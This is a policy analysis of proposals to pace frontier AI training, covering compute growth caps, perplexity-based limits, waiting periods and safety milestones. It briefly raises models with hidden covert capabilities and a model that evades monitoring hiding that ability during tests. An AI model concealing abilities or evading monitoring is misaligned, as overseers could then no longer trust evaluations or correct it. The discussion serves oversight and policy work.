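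Governments could also let safety researchers use better AI models before other researchers do. The AI Futures Project proposes that companies be allowed to use a model for AI research only nine months or more after it finishes training. Ideally, safety research, testing and monitoring would be exempt, unless the exemptions made the rule too easy to evade. Safety researchers could then use models up to nine months newer than those available to their colleagues. The rule has the largest effect when progress is fastest, so someone who doubts that AI will speed up research much has little reason to oppose it. However, auditors would have to decide what counts as safety research, and the same difficulty led the group to prefer publication for compute.

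### Nobody knows how much work is needed

The most serious objection to the output rule is that w is unknown, and evidence from the strongest current models does little to narrow it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined Anthropic's case that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. Their best guess was that the risk was low as of July, mainly because the models were not capable enough, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models might have "stronger covert capabilities than we believe".

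The review was fairly quick and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so a longer study with more access could reach a different conclusion. Anthropic could have blocked the review or cut parts of it, but made no redactions.

If weak abilities have kept people safe so far, w cannot be estimated from history. Suppose compute grew by 0.65 orders of magnitude a year without a catastrophe while the field produced 100 units of research a year. Dividing 100 by 0.65 gives a w of about 150, and the rule then returns a permitted factor of 4.5, which is just the historical trend. This calculation assumes that researchers must have done the necessary work because no disaster occurred. According to METR's reviewers, that work had not been the main protection.

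The workload may also jump from one tenfold increase to the next. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its analysis that relevant capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale". One of its arguments that hidden misalignment is unlikely relies on experience with earlier models, which would be weaker evidence after such a change. A single w for every scale would then be wrong, however carefully researchers had measured it on smaller models.

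A regulator could still use the rule by treating w as a range. Suppose w lies between 200 and 1,600, with each doubling equally likely. The median is about 570, which gives a growth factor of 1.50. A regulator that wants to be 90% sure of not underestimating the work has to use about 1,300, which gives 1.19. The range comes from the examples above, not from data, so these two factors show only how much the result depends on the desired confidence.

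If a regulator underestimates w, compute will grow too fast for safety research to keep up. A regulator who assumes that w is 400 will let compute grow almost 18-fold in five years. If w is actually 1,600, making models of that size safe takes 2,000 units of research, and researchers will have completed only 500. At the same yearly output, they will need another 15 years to catch up.

The quantities on the other side of the rule are also hard to track. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

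METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic defines that threshold roughly as progress at twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much to research. METR published the review in November, almost four months after mid-July. Benchmarks are also running out of hard tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. A regulator who updated the cap once a year could easily rely on figures from before a doubling in the pace of progress.

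### Whether safety research needs larger models

Another objection is that slowing compute growth also slows the safety research it is meant to let catch up, because researchers cannot study dangerous behaviour in models too weak to show it. Amodei raises this objection to the 2023 calls for a pause, arguing that the models of that time could not act coherently in the world and were hardly capable of serious deception or cyberattacks. He says using them to study alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

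In the output rule, r therefore depends on the size of the available models. Suppose researchers complete 25 useful units a year while the largest run is below ten times the baseline, and 100 a year once it exceeds that size. The next table shows how many units they complete before the largest run reaches a hundred times the baseline.

| Growth factor (g) | Years until ten times the baseline | Years until a hundred times | Research completed by then |
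|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 12.6 | 25.3 | 1,580 |
| 1.58 | 5 | 10 | 625 |
| 2.12 | 3.1 | 6.1 | 380 |
| 4.5 | 1.5 | 3.1 | 190 |

The slowest cap still yields the most research before models reach the largest size, even though researchers spend more than twelve years on models that teach them little. The dependence of safety research on larger models therefore does not show that a slow cap is less safe, as long as everyone obeys it. But because the early years achieve little, this dependence is a reason to use a falling growth factor, which would leave more of the time for research on larger models. If the cap is unlikely to last 25 years, a slow start could be a serious mistake, because the cap might collapse before researchers had worked with the models that teach them most.

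How much this objection matters in 2026 depends on whether current models are good enough to learn from. Amodei thinks they are and calls them "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. If so, researchers have plenty to study without larger training runs, and the objection is much weaker than it was in 2023.

Many safety researchers cannot access the newest models. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic working from records and interviews, and according to Brinsa it neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. In his September essay, published during that study, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to its employees' access. If other companies did the same, more people could study the strongest existing models without anyone training a larger one.

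## Limits tied to safety milestones instead of a yearly factor

A regulator could also set a limit, keep it until researchers reach a stated safety milestone, and then set the next one. It would not have to forecast how long safety research will take. Leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic each proposed a version of this in November 2026. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, would base the limits largely on how well a model predicts text, while Amodei would base them on what the model can do.

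### Pachocki's limits on loss

In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). The pre-training loss shows how badly it predicts text that it has not seen before. For each token, one takes the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p

N is the number of tokens, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Perplexity is e^loss. A perplexity of 2 means that the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens.

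*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict, and that other training methods mainly harness it. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that OpenAI has measured how well its models predict since at least 2019. Since GPT-3.5, it has measured this on internal code that it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability the models gave the correct token rose from 37% to 47%.

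*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki, who expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each one only when their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to today's method of reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers.

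The main advantage of a loss limit over a compute cap is that loss reflects better pre-training methods. If a new method halves the compute needed for a given loss, the limit stays at the same loss and a developer reaches it with half the compute. A loss limit therefore works much like a cap on effective compute for pre-training, except that the regulator doesn't have to estimate how fast methods improve. Those estimates differ so much that the choice of estimate can change the size of a permitted run by many orders of magnitude. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who, for this reason, considers perplexity a much better basis for pacing than compute alone.

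### Comparing and manipulating the numbers

Loss per token depends on how a company divides text into tokens. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage of code equally well, with a total loss of 1,170, but one company divides it into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,700. Their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.69. On OpenAI's scale, the first matches GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and the second is in the range that worries Pachocki.

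Dividing the total loss by the number of characters is a simple solution to this problem. The companies would also have to test their models on the same text. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) suggests that a third party could easily make a shared dataset. The dataset would have to stay secret, because a model trained on it would appear to predict text better than it does.

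A developer trying to stay under a limit has the opposite incentive, to make its model look worse. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a capable model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it assigns zero probability to a letter that does occur. Auditors would notice this trick, but they might find it harder to judge a company that trains its model to predict several tokens at once. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors inspect the training methods and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out hidden abilities.

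The progress that a given fall in loss represents is also hard to judge, because nobody knows how low loss can go. Text is partly unpredictable, so the floor is above zero, and Pachocki himself lists its unknown value as a difficulty. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 23% of the remaining avoidable loss if the floor is 0.50, but 55% if it is 0.65. Equal falls in loss may therefore represent very different gains in ability, which makes it difficult to space the limits sensibly.

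### Kaplan's figures

Kaplan replied on 4 December by publishing the loss curve of Anthropic's models. He called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces his examples, which compare loss with scores on Anthropic's internal capability index.

| OpenAI model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
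| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The o1 and o3 models gained their advantage over GPT-4o from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for outputs that score well. Anthropic's models show a similar pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

A loss limit of 0.89 would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Mowshowitz notes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's models had nearly the same loss from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit set in 2023 slightly below GPT-4's loss would therefore have allowed nearly everything OpenAI released until late 2025, including its first reasoning models. The same limit would be stricter now, because pre-training has improved quickly since GPT-5.3.

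Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, measured how much progress a loss limit would miss. He fitted a line to data from 19 reasoning models that anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026, to predict each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its loss and release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% (95% interval 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall.

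Ivanov concludes that a loss limit could at most halve the speed of progress if his result also holds for the leading companies' models, but he thinks it may not. Developers under a real limit would put more effort into the stages it does not cover. His result is nearly the same whether he measures loss on code or on other text. This partly answers Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who suspected that OpenAI's loss curve improved so fast because newer models train on more code.

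### Which of Kaplan's objections apply to compute

Like a loss limit, a cap on pre-training compute does not account for reinforcement learning. A FLOP cap can fix this by counting every stage of training, which a loss limit cannot do. But even a complete count can rank models wrongly. A cap set between the amounts of compute used in the final training runs of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 would have banned GPT-4.5, which used more, and permitted its successor, GPT-5.

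According to oaoage, Kaplan argues that companies could manipulate their loss by altering the training mix or the format of the test. This complaint applies less to compute, because neither change affects the number of operations a chip performs. A compute cap has its own loopholes, such as shorter number formats and unclear rules about which stages count, but an inspector can check a count of operations without judging whether the company chose its training data honestly.

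His remaining objection is that developers under a loss limit would turn to reinforcement learning. The Rupture Brief quotes him as saying this may be "a more dangerous path". Reinforcement learning rewards results, so a model may learn to get them in ways its developers did not intend. The objection applies equally to a cap on pre-training compute. It is weaker against a cap on all training compute, because reinforcement learning would use up part of the same allowance, but developers would still favour it if it improved their models more per operation than pre-training did.

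Larsen and colleagues think existing pre-trained models may be good enough for further reinforcement learning alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. That system could probably build still smarter ones without breaking the loss limit. If they are right, a lasting slowdown needs to cover more than pre-training, whether it limits loss or FLOP.

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), summarizing the reply, notes that both kinds of limit also leave time to discover better methods. Developers can use new methods at once to build more capable models under a compute cap, but under a loss limit they have to save some of the pre-training gains for later. If methods improved threefold a year and a limit stood for two years, a company that then broke it could use nine times as much effective compute with the same chips. Larsen and colleagues would therefore also restrict research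 into pre-training methods. Even without that restriction, they expect the proposal to do more good than harm, though less good than other ways of pacing.

Kaplan proposes measuring a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants Anthropic to share data with OpenAI and other developers. His proposed measures are closer to what people fear than loss or compute, but at least two are harder to measure accurately. A model that can evade monitoring may also be able to hide that ability in a test, and Kinniment and colleagues' warning about measurement applies to the speed-up of AI research.

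### Waiting periods and thresholds in Amodei's essay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlines a law for frontier AI based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. Under the speed limit, a company that trained a significantly stronger model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help develop the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, and the wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

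A waiting period does not limit the size of the next training run. It also does not stop AI from helping with research, because the company can keep using its previous model. If a company finishes a stronger model every 90 days, a 14-day wait leaves its researchers using the older one about 16% of the time, and a 60-day wait two thirds of the time. With a 90-day wait, each model would become available just as the next one was finished.

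In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) add the rule to the AI Futures Project's latest model of AI progress. In the model, a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126, or 2.6 and 2.1 days of delay per day of waiting. In September, Amodei had hoped for an extra year or two. Even if the ratio stayed at 2.1 for longer waits, a one-year delay would require a wait of almost six months, roughly double the longest he proposes.

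Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude models will follow once AI starts to improve itself. Six such waits would delay progress by 84 days, and only if all research stopped during each one. Anthropic decided to postpone pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, which is as long as three of these waits. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

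Of the five principles, the fifth, pacing the frontier, is the closest to a limit on growth. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Amodei had suggested two methods in September. One was to limit the compute that companies use for capabilities research. The other was to block models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security. He now prefers the capability thresholds, administered by a qualified agency, because they reward companies for making models safer, not just for slowing down. Parekh's summary of the five principles does not include a yearly rate of compute growth.

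The waiting period gives the number of months, m, for the step rule k^(12/m), but not the step size, k. If each step were fourfold, even a 90-day wait would be too short to restrain anyone.

### The growth factor seen afterwards

A milestone limit also implies a yearly growth factor, but nobody can calculate it until researchers reach the milestone. Suppose each limit permits ten times as much effective compute as the last, and developers use the whole allowance. If researchers take T years to reach the milestone between two limits, effective compute grows by a factor of 10^(1/T) a year. The last column of the table assumes that better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year.

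| Time to reach the milestone | Growth factor, effective compute | Growth factor, plain compute |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 100 | 33 |
| 1 year | 10 | 3.3 |
| 2 years | 3.2 | 1.05 |
| 5 years | 1.58 | 0.53 |
| Never | 1 | 0.33 |

A limit tied to safety milestones can turn out looser than the historical trend or stricter than any fixed factor proposed so far, because it is meant to depend on what researchers learn. A fixed yearly factor of 1.58 would permit a tenfold larger training run after five years even if nobody had learned to monitor the models. It would also make developers wait five years for a run of that size even if researchers had learned to monitor the models within one year.

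Training compute would grow in jumps, because companies would keep buying chips while they waited for the limit to rise. As with any compute overhang, they might train up to the new limit within months of reaching a milestone and skip the intermediate sizes. Smaller steps would reduce this problem but require more milestones, and even one is hard to define.

Milestones also give companies more to gain from safety research. A breakthrough in monitoring, for example, could raise a company's compute limit, which it would not do under a fixed factor. This incentive is weaker if the whole industry shares one milestone, as in Pachocki's proposal, because a company could let its competitors pay for the research and still benefit from the higher limit.

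### Investors and judges

A fixed factor makes planning easier, because a developer knows years in advance when it may train a model of a given size and can order chips and power for that date. Under milestones, the developer might finish a data centre years before it is allowed to use it for a run of that size, or have too little hardware if the limit rises earlier than expected.

The uncertainty may still cost investors less than a strict cap would, because the company could use the chips to serve customers while it waited. Parekh notes that a compute cap would directly reduce demand for chips, whereas capability thresholds would not. An investor might reasonably accept a less predictable rule that restricts less of the business.

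The harder problem is who decides when researchers have reached a milestone. Pachocki names no judge in his November proposal, although in his September essay he wanted auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce safety standards, according to Mink in *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown*. In another November essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for shared limits that rise only as safeguards are proven, but Parekh finds no government role or enforcement in it. Amodei wants a government agency that can stop a training run.

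A company that judges its own milestones has a strong reason to decide it has met them, but it also knows more about its models than any outsider. An agency would be more independent, but it could be incompetent or under political pressure. The AI Futures Project considers risk-based limits ideal if governments run them well, but more vulnerable to bad government than simpler rules because risk assessment is subjective. A fixed factor requires much less judgement once it is in force, because inspectors only have to establish how much compute a company used.

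The risk of a wrong approval also grows with each milestone. If a judge wrongly approves one milestone in ten, the chance of at least one wrong approval over five milestones is 41%. A fixed factor does not avoid that danger, since it lets developers move through all five training-run sizes on schedule, regardless of what researchers have found.

A law could require developers to both reach a safety milestone and wait a minimum time before each larger training run. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that companies test each new model for a fixed number of days before using it internally, starting at 10 and perhaps rising to 90, because some problems in stronger models take longer to appear. If each step allowed ten times more effective compute and steps were at least two years apart, effective compute could grow by at most a factor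 of about 3.2 a year, even if whoever judged the milestones approved every step.
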